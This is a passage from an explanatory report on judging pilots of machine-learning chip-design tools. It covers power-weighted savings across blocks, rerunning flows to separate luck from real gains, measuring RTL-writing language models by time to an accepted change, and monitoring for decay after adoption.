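The placer used more power on three of the 12 blocks, which the average doesn't show. Block L matters most because it uses 30% of the total power. Weighted by power, the saving over the 12 blocks is only 0.4%, worth about $860,000 against a cost of $2.04 million. The company's rule is flawed because it uses the plain average, while the cost calculation depends on the weighted saving. With 48 similar blocks, the placer could have passed the test and still lost money.

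Publishing the result for each block reveals such problems. Ziegler, Liu and Carloni did this for their 12 blocks. An older version of IBM's search made three of them worse overall, and a newer version made one worse. For more than 150 blocks of a 14 nm processor, they gave only averages (over 40% less TNS and over 10% less power), so readers can't tell how many blocks got worse.

The company should rerun both flows on J, K and L to see whether the losses persist. If the loss on L recurs, engineers can look for a cause, such as an unusually full floorplan or macros of many sizes, and may then want to exclude blocks of that kind. An exclusion rule based on these 12 blocks will look good on the same 12, so the company needs to test it on others.

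### Running both flows and keeping the better layout

Another response is to run both flows on every block and use the better layout. In the pilot, this would replace the three losses with zeros and raise the average saving to 2.2%, or 1.4% when weighted by power. But the company would have to pay for both flows at each netlist revision.

Machine time can grow quickly when a policy involves many runs. Kwon and colleagues report that IBM's automatic search made 173 runs on one floating-point block with 75,000 gates. At about eight hours a run, that is nearly 1,400 machine-hours. The runs were spread over five rounds, so engineers waited about five times as long as they would have for a single run.

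A company can limit the cost by concentrating on the blocks with the most room for improvement. IBM built a scheduler that starts with the blocks in the worst condition. After tuning six of the 12 test blocks, it had achieved 58 of the 62 percentage points of improvement in total negative slack that came from tuning all 12, and 9 of the 10 points of power saving.

The 2.2% overstates the saving to expect from the policy, because some of the winning layouts were lucky. Suppose two flows are equally good on a block and power varies between runs with an SD of 1%. The better of two results, one from each flow, will on average be 0.56% below the flows' shared mean. That saving is real if the company manufactures that exact layout, but if the netlist changes and the flow has to run again, the expected saving is zero.

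To estimate the lasting gain from picking the winner of the first pair of runs, the company reruns the winning flow and counts only the second result. If savings follow a bell curve with the pilot's mean and SD, picking winners would appear to save 2.1% in the first runs. With a run-to-run SD of 1%, the reruns would show about 1.9%, hardly more than the 1.8% from always using the placer. Power varied by only about 0.3% across the San Diego group's nine AlphaChip runs on Ariane, and with so little variation nearly all of the extra gain from picking winners would remain. Timing varied much more, so the rerun matters most when timing decides the winner.

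Ziegler, Reddy and Franch ran the best settings from each method 50 times to see how repeatable the results were. On their combined measure of run-to-run variation, SynTunSys's best settings scored 38.6, almost as much as the default settings at 41.0. Starting from saved parts of the best layout, such as the positions of its registers, cut the score to between 9 and 16. Reusing part of a good layout can therefore help later revisions keep a good result that came partly from chance.

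### Counting accepted changes

Pilots of language models that write RTL need a different measure. According to *GenAI for Systems* (2026), companies mostly use these models as assistants and accept their output only after simulation, synthesis checks and human review.

A pilot can use Wang's measure, the time to an accepted change, and count requests that never succeed as taking the full time allowed. For example, suppose a team gives an agent ten requests and allows five days for each. Reviewers accept six of the changes after one day each and never accept the other four. The average is one day for the successes, but $(6 \times 1 + 4 \times 5)/10 = 2.6$ days over all ten. Engineers who complete all ten in 2.5 days each would be slightly faster.

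Success rates also vary by type of task. Of the 232 agent tasks that Park and colleagues logged, 71.6% succeeded. The rate was 85% for documentation, 53% for synthesis and optimisation, and 50% for connecting the design to working hardware. Without the 53 documentation tasks, the rate falls to 68%. About half of the generated edits that the team tracked needed correction, and a developer reviewed every output before it went further. A pilot should therefore report results by type of task and include reviewers' hours in its costs.

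### Watching for decay after adoption

A learned method can lose its advantage after adoption if the designs or tools change, or if the existing flow improves. On the 7 nm Ariane design, for example, Cadence's 2021 placer used 4% less wire than its 2019 release.

The simplest safeguard is to keep running the current version of the old flow on a random sample of blocks, with the same machine time as the new flow. Twelve comparisons a quarter would give 48 in a year, enough to narrow the interval in the worked example to 1.1–2.5%. The company can pool the results only if the placer and tools stay much the same that year.

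The company should also record how often engineers reject the placer's layout. The placer lost on three of the 12 pilot blocks, or 25%. If that rate still holds, seven or more losses in 12 blocks would happen by chance only about one time in 70, so seven is a reasonable point to investigate. A rise in manual repair hours can give an earlier warning, because engineers may fix bad layouts without reporting them as failures.

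Each record should include the tool version, the model version, the inputs, the check results and the reason for accepting the layout. Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues argue that engineers need this kind of evidence as well as a passing result. The records can also supply training data. Kwon and colleagues trained their model on IBM's archive, which then held over 300,000 runs from ordinary tuning work.

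Industrial teams often receive new tool versions every week or two, according to Kwon and colleagues, so repeating the full pilot for each release is impractical. Running each release on a few fixed blocks can catch sudden failures. The full pilot is worth repeating after a major tool release, a retraining, a move to a new node or a change in the kind of block. It needs new blocks each time because engineers will have tuned on the old ones.

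IBM's published test on a new node shows why one good result is not enough to justify adopting a method. Kwon and colleagues applied a model trained on 14 nm data to one 7 nm block. TNS improved from −60.0 to −4.4 ns and power fell by 1.6%, while the congestion score got slightly worse. The test compared the new settings with the defaults, but the new settings also included those that engineers had chosen for the 14 nm version, so it can't separate the model's contribution from the engineers'. A repeat pilot would also test the engineers' old settings alone, and would use more than one block.
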